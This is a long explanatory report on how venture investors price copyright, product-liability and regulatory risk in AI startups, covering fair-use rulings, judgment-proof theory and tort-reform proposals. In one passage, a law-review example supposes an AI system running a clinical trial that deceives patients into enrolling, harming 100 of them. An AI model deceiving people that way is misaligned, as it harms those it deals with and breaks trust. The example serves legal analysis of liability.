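# How Venture Investors Price Legal and Regulatory Risk in AI Startups

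## How venture funds work and which legal risks AI startups carry

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most AI startups depend on it because they spend heavily on computing and staff for years before they earn a profit, and banks seldom lend to unprofitable companies with little collateral. Many also carry legal exposure, meaning possible losses from lawsuits, fines, bans or new rules. How an investor prices that exposure depends partly on the law and partly on how venture funds make money.

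### Funds, rounds and valuations

A venture fund is usually a partnership with a life of about ten years. Pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families supply nearly all the money and have no say in which companies the fund backs. The venture firm that runs the fund picks the companies, often takes a seat on their boards, and typically charges about 2% of the fund a year plus 20% of the profit. The fund gets no cash back until one of its companies lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer for its shares.

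Venture funds make most of their profit from very few companies. For example, a fund might put $5 million into each of twenty startups. Ten fail and return nothing, six return the $5 million, three return $15 million each, and one returns $200 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $275 million, but without the one big success it would have got back only $75 million. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical, and it is why venture investors care so much about how large a company could become. A lawsuit that stops the big success would make this fund lose money overall, whereas a lawsuit against one of the ten failures would not add to its losses.

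Startups raise money in rounds, often a year or two apart, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. In each round the company issues new shares at a price it negotiates with the investors. That price implies a post-money valuation, which is what the company is taken to be worth just after the round, including the new money. If an investor pays $10 million for 20% of a startup, the post-money valuation is $50 million, and a founder who owned half of the company before the round owns 40% after it.

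A startup's valuation is inferred from the price of a small stake, and nobody has offered to buy the whole company at that figure. New shares also tend to carry rights that founders' shares lack. The most important is a liquidation preference, which lets the investor recover its money before ordinary shareholders receive anything when the company is sold or wound up. An investor worried about a lawsuit can therefore ask for stronger rights instead of a lower valuation, and the published valuation will not reflect that worry.

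Limited liability caps a fund's losses, because shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If a court orders a startup with $80 million to pay $1 billion, a fund that invested $10 million loses only that $10 million. Investors can still be liable for their own conduct. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a defendant alongside it in a copyright suit by The New York Times. According to *Generative AI*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's tracker of court cases, the newspaper's claims against Microsoft concern its own alleged part in the copying and its own products, such as Bing Chat, rather than its shareholding.

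### Four kinds of legal exposure

Copyright claims over training data are the most common type of large suit. Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it copyrighted, and the owners sue over the unlicensed copying. The leading example is the group of cases that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, a dozen of which went to a single judge in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Smaller companies, such as the music generator Suno, face similar claims. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new suits that month for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders.

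Claims for harm to users rest on older law, mainly negligence and product liability. Families have sued Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, over the deaths of teenagers who used it. Plaintiffs in such cases must show that the product's design or the company's carelessness caused the harm, and the sum at stake depends on how a jury values the particular injury.

Privacy and consumer-protection enforcement comes mostly from public authorities. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition startup, €30.5 million for building its database from photographs scraped from the web. Private plaintiffs can also sue under privacy law. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives a group of plaintiffs a 23% stake in Clearview instead of a fixed cash payment, so existing shareholders bear the cost directly through dilution.

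The fourth kind of legal risk comes from new AI statutes. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company or lower for a startup. A startup with €2 million in turnover risks a fine of at most €140,000 for a banned use. Its investors are likely to care more about losing the product or the cost of complying than about the fine.

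### Fair use and statutory damages

Copyright liability can far exceed a startup's value because US law allows statutory damages for each work infringed. An owner who registered a work in time can claim these damages without proving any actual loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

Training sets hold millions of works, so even the statutory minimum of $750 per work can produce a large total. The publishers suing OpenAI assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. That comes to $8.1 billion at the minimum and $1.6 trillion at $150,000 per work. These totals are not forecasts, because late registration can rule out statutory damages for a work, a court may count a whole compilation as one work, and no judge is likely to award a trillion dollars.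 But once the infringement and the number of works are settled, a judge can rarely award less than the minimum, and both sides bargain with it in mind. The book authors who settled with Anthropic got about $3,000 a book, four times the minimum.

Against all of this a developer has one defence that can bring the bill for training to zero. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without a licence. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), sets out the four factors that judges weigh:

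- the purpose and character of the use;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant took;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Much of the argument is about whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original, or whether it replaces the original in its market. Courts decide each case on its facts, so a ruling for one developer does not settle the question for others.

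### Where the US rulings stand in late 2026

An AI company may copy protected works when it acquires them, when it trains on them, and when its product reproduces them for a user. Developers have done best in court on training. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training a generative model on books was fair use on the evidence before them. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called the technology "spectacularly" transformative. Judge Vincent Chhabria ruled for Meta days later.

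Although the results were similar, the two judges disagreed about whether competition from AI-written books counts as harm under copyright law. The writers who sued had argued that such books would flood the market and reduce sales of their own. Alsup held that this competition does not count as harm. Chhabria thought it might, under the name "market dilution", but ruled for Meta on the point because the writers had brought no evidence of it. Other plaintiffs with better evidence can raise the argument again. The US Copyright Office had already endorsed the theory in May 2025, in guidance that does not bind the courts.

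The two judges also split over how the companies got the books. Anthropic had downloaded copies from pirate sites and allegedly kept them as a permanent library. Alsup declined to excuse that and sent the claim to trial, and the settlement followed. Meta had used pirate sites too, but Chhabria found, in Cleary Gottlieb's account, that this did "not move the needle". An investor can ask a startup where its data came from but can't know in advance which judge would hear a case against it.

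The first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search tool for lawyers and trained it partly on questions that contractors had written from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. Bibas (2025), the trial judge, revised his own 2023 opinion to rule for Thomson Reuters, and he later called the questions in the case hard. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026.

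Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. Ross used Westlaw's headnotes to build a product with the same purpose as the headnotes, helping lawyers find relevant law. Training was only a step toward that product, so the judges found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had also advertised itself against Westlaw and hoped to replace it, which decided the question of market harm. Ross could have written its questions from millions of free court opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court responded that "ease is not a justification for copying".

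The reach of the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross is disputed. Ross's tool returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text, and the judges said explicitly that the case did not involve generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nonetheless expect litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court erred on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but most of the big generative AI cases are in California and New York. If other courts adopt any of the reasoning, it will most likely be the attention to what the finished product competes with, which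 is bad for a startup that tells investors it will replace the company whose data it trained on.

The law is least settled on copying in a product's output. Disney and Universal allege that the image generator Midjourney works as "a virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. The New York Times filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reciting, closely summarising or mimicking its articles. OpenAI replied that someone the newspaper paid had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. In music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge seemed open in October 2026 to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, the same judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained of getting no clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, Law360 reported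 in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

The next big decision should come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, both sides in the OpenAI cases asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The US government supports OpenAI and argues that training should not expose developers to broad liability, Law360 reported in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Khosla Ventures, a venture firm that invested early in OpenAI, also supports the company, while the venture capitalist Michael Moritz filed in support of neither side. The loser will probably appeal, so startups that raise money in 2027 will most likely not have a final answer.

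### Three sizes of loss and three responses

Whether a legal cost is one-off or recurring can matter more to investors than the headline sum. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year and buyers value it at twenty times its earnings, or $1 billion. A one-off settlement of $30 million reduces its value by about $30 million. If a ruling instead obliges the company to buy licences for $30 million every year, its earnings fall to $20 million and, at the same multiple, its value falls to $400 million.

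Some legal losses end the company. A court can order a business to stop using infringing material, and regulators have targeted models themselves. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. A startup can also run out of money long before any judgment, even if it has a sound fair-use defence. Ross shut its platform in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the suit.

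Investors who know all this can respond in three broad ways. They can discount for the risk by paying less for an exposed company's shares or declining to invest. They can ignore it and pay what they would have paid without the lawsuits, perhaps because one huge success matters so much more to a fund than one more failure. Or they can pass it to someone else, such as the founders, an insurer or a supplier that promises to cover the claims. Discounting should lower the valuations of exposed companies. If investors ignore the risk, exposed companies should be valued no differently from others, and the same may be true if investors pass it on, so valuations alone cannot distinguish between these two responses.

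## What economic theory predicts about pricing legal risk

An investor who discounts for legal exposure must estimate the expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. This calculation gives a benchmark for judging what investors do. It also produces some odd results, because potential damages are often a poor guide to what a company's shares should cost.

### One startup and four legal outcomes

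Take a startup with a 10% chance of being worth $5 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $500 million. If it succeeds, it has a 30% chance of losing in court, so there is a 3% chance that it both succeeds and loses its case. The table shows how much each of four legal outcomes would reduce the startup's expected value. If the startup succeeds, it is certain to owe the licence fee, regardless of the court case.

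| Outcome | Chance | Loss to shareholders | Expected loss | Fall in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement of $500 million | 3% | $500 million | $15 million | 3% |
| Ban that ends the company | 3% | $5 billion | $150 million | 30% |
| Damages of $50 billion | 3% | $5 billion | $150 million | 30% |
| Licence fee that takes a fifth of the company's value | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | 20% |

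An investor who would otherwise have agreed to a valuation of $500 million should offer $485 million because of the possible settlement. This adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in the investor's other estimates. Raising the estimated chance of success from 10% to 11%, for example, adds $50 million, more than three times what the settlement takes off. Ignoring a settlement of this size may be careless, but it changes the valuation by only 3%.

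The licence fee is only twice as large as the settlement, but it lowers the expected value by nearly seven times as much because the startup pays it every time it succeeds. A ban is worse still, and each additional ten percentage points in its probability lowers the expected value by $50 million. The two California judges who ruled on AI training in 2025 disagreed about what counts as market harm, so two sensible investors could easily differ by ten points on the chance of a ban and so value the same company $50 million apart.

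To shareholders, the $50 billion award is no worse than the ban. The expected damages are 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is three times the startup's expected value. Because of limited liability, shareholders bear only $150 million of this, and claimants don't recover the rest. A $500 billion award would lower the share price no further.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard model of how such a defendant behaves. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm an accident does, and y the company's assets. Spending more on care makes an accident less likely, and the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But if y is less than L, a company that cares only about the average outcome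 will minimise x + p(x)y, because it cannot lose more than y. It will therefore take too little care, and none if y is small enough. It will also enter businesses it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

Suppose the startup has succeeded and is worth $5 billion, and its product has a 30% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. A precaution that lowers the chance to 10% is worth 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion, to shareholders, and 20% of $50 billion, or $10 billion, to everyone, victims included. If it costs $3 billion, it is well worth taking, but the company will not take it. Shareholders would pay nothing for a precaution that left the odds alone but cut the harm from $50 billion to $10 billion, since either amount would wipe out their $5 billion. Gabriel Weil,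 a law professor at Touro University, similarly argues in Noema that once an AI system that kills a million people has bankrupted its company, further harm has no effect on the company's finances.

The argument holds only when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. A $500 million settlement against a $5 billion company does not meet this condition. Small startups meet it at much lower levels of harm than large ones. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds a "classic judgment-proof problem" among companies that sell AI legal help, because many are young, have little money and could harm large numbers of users with bad advice.

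The result also depends on the liability rule. Shavell's company has the weakest incentive to take care under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. It can therefore avoid liability entirely by being careful enough, which is a stronger incentive than only making an accident less likely. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale Law School professor Ketan Ramakrishnan applies this to a hypothetical AI developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million would cut the chance to 1%, $50 million to 0.5%, and $200 million to 0.1%.

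The $200 million option is by far the best for society. Under strict liability, though, the developer will choose the $10 million option, because its owners then expect to lose another 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, and any further precaution costs them more than it saves. A negligence rule improves matters if a court would accept the $50 million option as reasonable care, because the developer would then spend $50 million to avoid the $10 million option's total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives a significant incentive to choose the $200 million option. On these figures that incentive cannot be large enough, since an owner who took no precautions would expect to lose only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million.

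Shavell also assumed that care costs effort rather than money. When it costs money, a company close to insolvency pays for it partly with money its victims would otherwise have collected as damages. This makes care cheaper for the owners, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can then induce more care than negligence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the effect is weak where accidents are rare, so it does little to prevent catastrophes.

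Insurance could turn the losses a company would never bear into an annual premium. But a company indifferent to risk will not buy insurance voluntarily, since much of the premium would cover those losses, and this is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental liability, including one of drilling companies. Like startups, those companies have few assets, but the harm they cause is easier to see and trace than most harm from software.

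### Failed startups and early exits

The example includes no legal cost in the 90% of cases in which the startup fails, which is accurate for investors. A failed startup has little worth seizing and its staff leave, so plaintiffs seldom gain by suing it. Trout notes that most of what AI startups own is intangible, and that California, where much of the industry works, does not enforce clauses that stop employees joining a competitor. If the startup does $50 million of harm on its way to failure, perhaps by leaking personal data, the expected harm is $45 million, three times the expected cost of the $500 million settlement. The investors lose nothing from that harm.

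This also gives founders a reason to put off legal precautions that they expect to be able to take later. Removing the risk of the $500 million settlement is worth $15 million to investors today, because they will probably never face it. If the startup succeeds, removing the same risk is worth 30% of $500 million, or $150 million. The reasoning for waiting works for privacy controls or age checks, which a company can add as it grows. It works less well for training data, because a company that has copied books without permission cannot undo the copying later.

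Early investors may also have sold their shares before a claim arrives. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross five years after the company shut down, which is half the life of a typical venture fund. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the "judgment proof" defendant, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. A fund that has sold its shares is more like the disappearing defendant, because claimants can still sue the company but cannot reach some of the money made from its risky decisions.

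Early investors who sell before a ban still bear the expected loss if buyers price the risk correctly. Suppose a successful startup would sell for $5 billion with no legal risk, but it has a 30% chance of a ban that would make it worthless. Buyers who recognize that risk will pay $3.5 billion, so the early investors bear the whole discount. Buyers who put the chance at only 10% will pay $4.5 billion, overpaying by $1 billion and sparing the early investors that much of the expected loss. Early exit therefore weakens early investors' incentive to price legal risk only to the extent that later buyers underestimate it.

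Some claims fail against every defendant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, since victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. An investor who doubts that plaintiffs can prove causation should use a figure well below 30%, however dangerous the product is.

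### When one ruling hits the whole portfolio

Venture funds cope with failure by holding many companies. That works when companies fail for different reasons, but a Supreme Court decision that training on copyrighted work is not fair use would affect most AI developers at once.

Suppose a fund owns shares in two startups that have each succeeded and each face a 30% chance of a ban. If the two cases are independent, the fund has a 9% chance of losing both companies, a 42% chance of losing exactly one, and a 49% chance of keeping both. If a single ruling decides both cases, the fund has a 30% chance of losing both and a 70% chance of keeping both. The average loss is 30% either way. Adding more AI companies to the fund would not reduce this risk, since the same ruling would decide their cases too.

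An investor who looks only at average returns should therefore pay the same for these shares whether or not their risks are linked. Linked risks should lower the price only if the fund's backers or managers dislike large swings. Pension funds and endowments can mostly absorb such swings because a venture fund is a small part of what they own, though less so if the rest of their portfolio is also full of technology shares. The fund's managers have more reason to worry, because their share of the profit and their ability to raise the next fund both depend on this one portfolio.

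A risk shared by all developers might reduce a startup's value less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, if every developer has to buy licences, they can all raise their prices, so customers pay part of the fee. A startup that alone had to pay would have to absorb the cost or lose customers to competitors. Second, the government might step in. Trout describes "charity hazard", the tendency to take risks in the expectation of a government rescue, and argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse. The US government has already sided with OpenAI on fair use. If investors expect Congress to reverse two out of three disastrous rulings, the chance of a lasting ban falls from 30% to 10%, and so does the discount. Some companies base their business plans on the hope of changing the law, a strategy known as regulatory entrepreneurship.

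Many legal risks are largely specific to one company. The outcome of a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager depends on what the chatbot did and what its developer knew, although one large verdict will encourage lawyers to bring similar suits.

### Reasons to expect a larger discount

Several arguments suggest instead that investors should be cautious even when they cannot lose more than they put in. One is that uncertainty makes it worth waiting. Suppose investors must spend $300 million to give the startup its 10% chance of success, and face the 30% risk of a ban. The expected value is $350 million, so investing now gains them $50 million on average. If they can wait for the ruling, they will invest only if it goes the startup's way. That gives them a 70% chance of an average profit of $200 million, which is worth $140 million, so waiting is better even though investing now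 is profitable. On this view, unsettled law can hold back good projects as well as bad ones.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the opportunity still exists after the ruling. If rivals move first and the startup's chance of success falls to 5%, its expected value after a favourable ruling is $250 million, less than the $300 million it needs, so waiting is worth nothing. Trout describes frontier AI as an aggressive race for market share, which would make delay damaging. Because startups raise money in rounds, venture funds can also invest a small amount now and a larger amount after the ruling. Theory alone is not enough to show whether legal uncertainty delays much investment in practice.

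Another argument is that a founder who ignores legal risk at the seed stage may have to accept a lower price from later investors and buyers. By the time a company lists, public investors have lawyers, published accounts and a list of the lawsuits. Before Anthropic listed, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) named regulation among investors' worries, along with heavy spending and debt. The IPO and a private placement still raised about $119.5 billion at an implied valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The amount raised suggests that investors weren't panicking about the law, but legal risk may still have lowered the price, because nobody can observe what the shares would have fetched without it.

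A corporate buyer may discount a startup more heavily for legal risk than the stock market would. Suppose a large technology company considers buying the startup that faces a 30% chance of a $50 billion award. If the buyer would be responsible for the award, its expected loss is $15 billion, three times what the startup is worth, so it should refuse to buy at any price. It could keep the startup as a separate subsidiary, whose debts it would not normally owe, but courts sometimes hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary. Damages that the startup's shareholders could safely ignore might therefore still prevent them from selling it to a corporate buyer.

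A company also has more to lose as it grows. In 2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, while many startups plausibly could not. Anthropic, worth about $60 billion by Trout's figures, was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. Anthropic's late-2026 share sales brought in about six times that $20 billion. For the largest developers, the judgment-proof problem now begins at a far higher level of harm, but one still well below their market value, because a disaster that led to hundreds of billions in claims would also frighten off investors and customers.

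Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, add that a bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its present assets. In the startup example, the $5 billion valuation already includes those profits. Evans and Gilpatric also found that a company may take more care than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat of bankruptcy, but takes even less care than the judgment-proof model implies if the main threat is running out of money. This is because spending on safety makes running out of money more likely. Most young AI companies are surely in more danger of running out of money than of being bankrupted by lawsuits. Trout warns that the model suits a steady business better than one that has bet everything on a new product.

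Trout thinks limited assets are a smaller problem for frontier AI than the race among developers, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. This is a hunch about companies with unusually rich backers, so we can infer little from it about a startup with eighteen months of cash left.

### Proposals to restore the incentive

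The arguments above do not cover harm larger than any company can pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind. Under Weil's proposal, when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victims lost, to reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

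*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system running a clinical trial deceives patients into enrolling, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 patients, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

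In the running example, a $2 billion award would cost the owners of a successful $5 billion company 40% of its value, so investors would have a strong reason to ask about near misses. The same award would bankrupt a $50 million startup, but its owners would lose no more than they would from a $50 million award, so the judgment-proof problem remains for small companies. Weil proposes requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not afford a policy could deploy its system only if it persuaded its investors to put up enough money to cover the risk.

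Weil admits that there are legal obstacles. US courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. State courts could change their own rules on recklessness, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks such awards might violate constitutional due process. Trout also doubts that courts can find small harms that reliably indicate the large risks, or estimate those risks consistently, and suspects that companies would rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that any safety policy needs some estimate of the risk, and that a jury looking at an actual failure has more information than a regulator has beforehand.

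Weil also concedes that the scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think that they are. If the chance of a near miss is one in ten, a developer deciding whether to deploy expects to pay a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, unless courts raise the award to compensate. Companies might also learn to prevent small failures without making large ones any less likely. Weil accepted this possibility in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and said that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small and large harms are connected.

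Trout would rather charge for the risk in advance. Developers of the largest models would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the danger, and the government would cover catastrophic losses. The fee would appear in a company's costs at once, so investors could not ignore it or sell before it fell due. Setting the fee would be difficult because Trout wants to include developers among the experts surveyed, and they would save money by playing down the risk. Trout relies on a scoring method that rewards honest answers, but admits that the method needs more testing.

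The nuclear industry offers another model. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes that developers should be strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap. Trout points out that a company's liability is already limited in practice by what it can pay. Weil rejects this model for AI, arguing that engineers know how to make reactors safe but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. That would compensate victims and might encourage companies to police each other, but careful companies would also have to pay for harm caused by careless ones.

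Two older remedies would affect venture investors more directly. The first is to require a minimum level of assets before a company enters a dangerous business. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. For example, a startup could not launch if it first had to hold $50 billion. The second is to make shareholders pay when the company cannot. Shavell thinks this works to the degree that the people who become liable have money at stake and can control the company's conduct. Venture funds with board seats often have that control. But a fund could respond by giving up its board seats, which would leave startups with less supervision, and many funds would stop investing in risky products, including some worth having.

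Making companies pay more could also discourage them from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that tests its model and writes down the dangers creates evidence that future plaintiffs can use to show that the company knew of the risk and should pay punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check the testing before anyone is hurt. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could make AI safer and still leave the public worse off if the cost of insuring against injury rose by more than the extra safety was worth.

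## What investors say about legal risk

Investors rarely explain in public how a lawsuit affected the price they paid. Most of their public comments on legal risk come from interviews about companies they have already invested in, submissions to lawmakers and a few surveys. Investors who turned a startup down because of its legal exposure seldom announce it, so the interviews over-represent those who judged the risk acceptable.

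### Suno's backers

In March 2024, Antonio Rodriguez, a partner at the venture firm Matrix and an early investor in the music generator Suno, told Rolling Stone that he knew the major record labels might sue the company, as they did that June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno could get sued by the record business*, he called this "the risk we had to underwrite when we invested in the company". He added that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started with label deals, because he thought its founders "needed to make this product without the constraints".

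Underwriting a risk means assessing it and agreeing to bear it, usually for a price. Rodriguez had clearly thought about lawsuits, but he didn't say whether Matrix paid less for its shares because of them. His remark about label deals is more informative. In the example of the $500 million startup, the licence fee lowered the valuation far more than the possible settlement did. An investor who reasons this way will prefer a startup that might be sued to one that pays for licences from the beginning. Rodriguez may also have been thinking of delay, or of limits that the labels would have put on the product. He knew the industry from his work as a Matrix partner with the Echo Nest, a music-data company that Spotify bought.

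On the day the labels sued, SiliconANGLE (2024) described his remarks in the interview as an apparent admission that Suno used copyrighted music. In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Universal and Sony quote his remark about label deals as something an early investor "admitted", replacing his "we" with the company's name. Suno (2026) conceded that the words appeared in Rolling Stone but rejected the labels' reading of them. The remark adds little evidence of copying, since Suno admits in the same filing that it trained on tens of millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube. It could matter more to the labels' claim that the infringement was wilful, which would raise the maximum statutory damages, but an investor's reason for buying shares is weak evidence of what the founders knew.

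A post by another Suno investor concerned market harm, the fair-use factor on which Ross lost. In February 2026 C.C. Gong, a principal at Menlo Ventures, wrote on X that she had "personally shifted most of my listening to Suno" because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations. She later deleted the post. According to Tangermann's *Lead Investor in Music Generation App Suno Deletes Tweet*, Suno's fair-use defence rests on the claim that its songs do not compete directly with the recordings it trained on. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for licensed training data, predicted that the post would be brought up in court. One person's listening habits prove little about a market, but evidence that customers will abandon an existing product for a new one appeals to venture investors and would also help a copyright plaintiff.

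By July 2026 Menlo was more careful. In *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026), a Fortune reporter asked Amy Wu Martin, who led the firm's investment, what would happen if Suno lost and had to give the music industry a cut of the songs its users generate. Wu Martin would not discuss it. "There's just a lot of conversations in the works," she said. Menlo had put more money into Suno only the month before, at more than twice the valuation of its first investment, so it had presumably considered the question. But opposing lawyers read the press, so Wu Martin had good reason to stay quiet however much Menlo had discounted for a loss.

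In support of Suno, she argues that people now make songs purely for their own enjoyment and that this habit will outlast the legal uncertainty. The habit could help or hurt Suno in court. Songs made for one listener do not crowd streaming services, but people may spend time on them that they would otherwise have spent on licensed recordings, as Gong apparently did.

### Two messages in October 2023

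In October 2023, Axios asked several venture capitalists who had backed leading developers of large language models about the copyright suits. *The big risk behind the AI investment boom* reported that none "sounded even the least bit concerned" and that none would speak on the record. Several relied on fair use, at least for data already used in training. One argued that the precedent of Napster, the file-sharing service that record labels defeated in court, did not apply because models do not store and look up copies. Another compared training to the way people learn from reading.

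The two California rulings on training later partly supported these investors' views. But Anthropic still paid a settlement over how it had obtained its books, an issue the investors did not address in their arguments to Axios. Their caveat about past data also matters, because a developer might have to license new data for each new model. Axios warned that licensing fees could "eviscerate the cost structures" of companies already spending heavily on computing.

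One investor was reassured that large technology companies were investing too: "I suspect they will have researched this with their in-house lawyers." Any such research would have assessed the risk to a company that could pay for licences or a large settlement, whereas the same claims might bankrupt a startup. If investors all rely on one another for legal research, there is also a risk that none of them may have done it.

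At the end of the same month, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent a very different message to the US Copyright Office, which was studying AI and copyright. a16z (2023) wrote that investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI on the understanding that "any copying necessary to extract statistical facts is permitted". It argued that making developers bear the cost of actual or potential copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" AI development. The firm added that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to afford licences but smaller startups would be shut out.

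The unworried investors and a16z may well have both believed that courts would find training to be fair use. The investors were describing what they expected, while a16z was describing what would happen if that expectation proved wrong. If a16z's account is accurate, investors treated the chance of losing as close to zero and invested billions with little or no discount for it, which would be closer to ignoring the risk than to pricing it.

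There are reasons to doubt a16z's account, however. The firm was trying to persuade officials not to change the law, and investors' reliance on existing rules is a standard argument against change. It also spent more than $800,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, on AI, cryptocurrencies and other matters, according to The Lever's *The Battle for Global AI Dominance*. It did not name any deal that it had abandoned or repriced because of copyright. It called the expectations "settled" twenty months before the two California rulings on training, when its best precedents concerned search engines, book search and video-game emulators.

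a16z also told the Copyright Office that voluntary licensing was impossible, and that any scheme paying owners more than a negligible sum would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It showed no calculation. In music, at least, licensing has proved compatible with raising money: Suno signed a deal with Warner in November 2025 and raised $400 million the following June. But a few companies own most commercially valuable recordings, whereas the text on the web belongs to millions of people, so a16z's objection is stronger for language models.

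### Angel investors and copyright in 2011

When researchers ask investors about proposed laws, most say that legal risk puts them off. The largest such survey relating to copyright dates from 2011, when Congress was considering two anti-piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act. Consultants at Booz & Company surveyed 189 American angel investors (wealthy people who invest their own money in very young companies) and interviewed 24 venture capitalists for *The Impact of U.S. Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment* (Le Merle, Sarma and colleagues, 2011).

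The questions concerned websites and services that distribute other people's content, such as YouTube. A 1998 law protects these companies from liability for what users upload if they remove infringing material when its owner complains. Eighty percent of the angels agreed that they were uncomfortable investing where the regulatory framework was ambiguous, and 89% agreed that they were uncomfortable where damages were uncertain and potentially large. They also rated their interest in one such company on a seven-point scale, first under current law and then under various changes to it.

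| Change in the law | Interested before | Interested after |
|---|---|---|
| Limit penalties for websites acting in good faith | 27% | 58% |
| Let websites resolve disputes quickly | 27% | 57% |
| Make licences cheaper and simpler to obtain | 27% | 50% |
| Make it easier to prosecute users | 27% | 14% |
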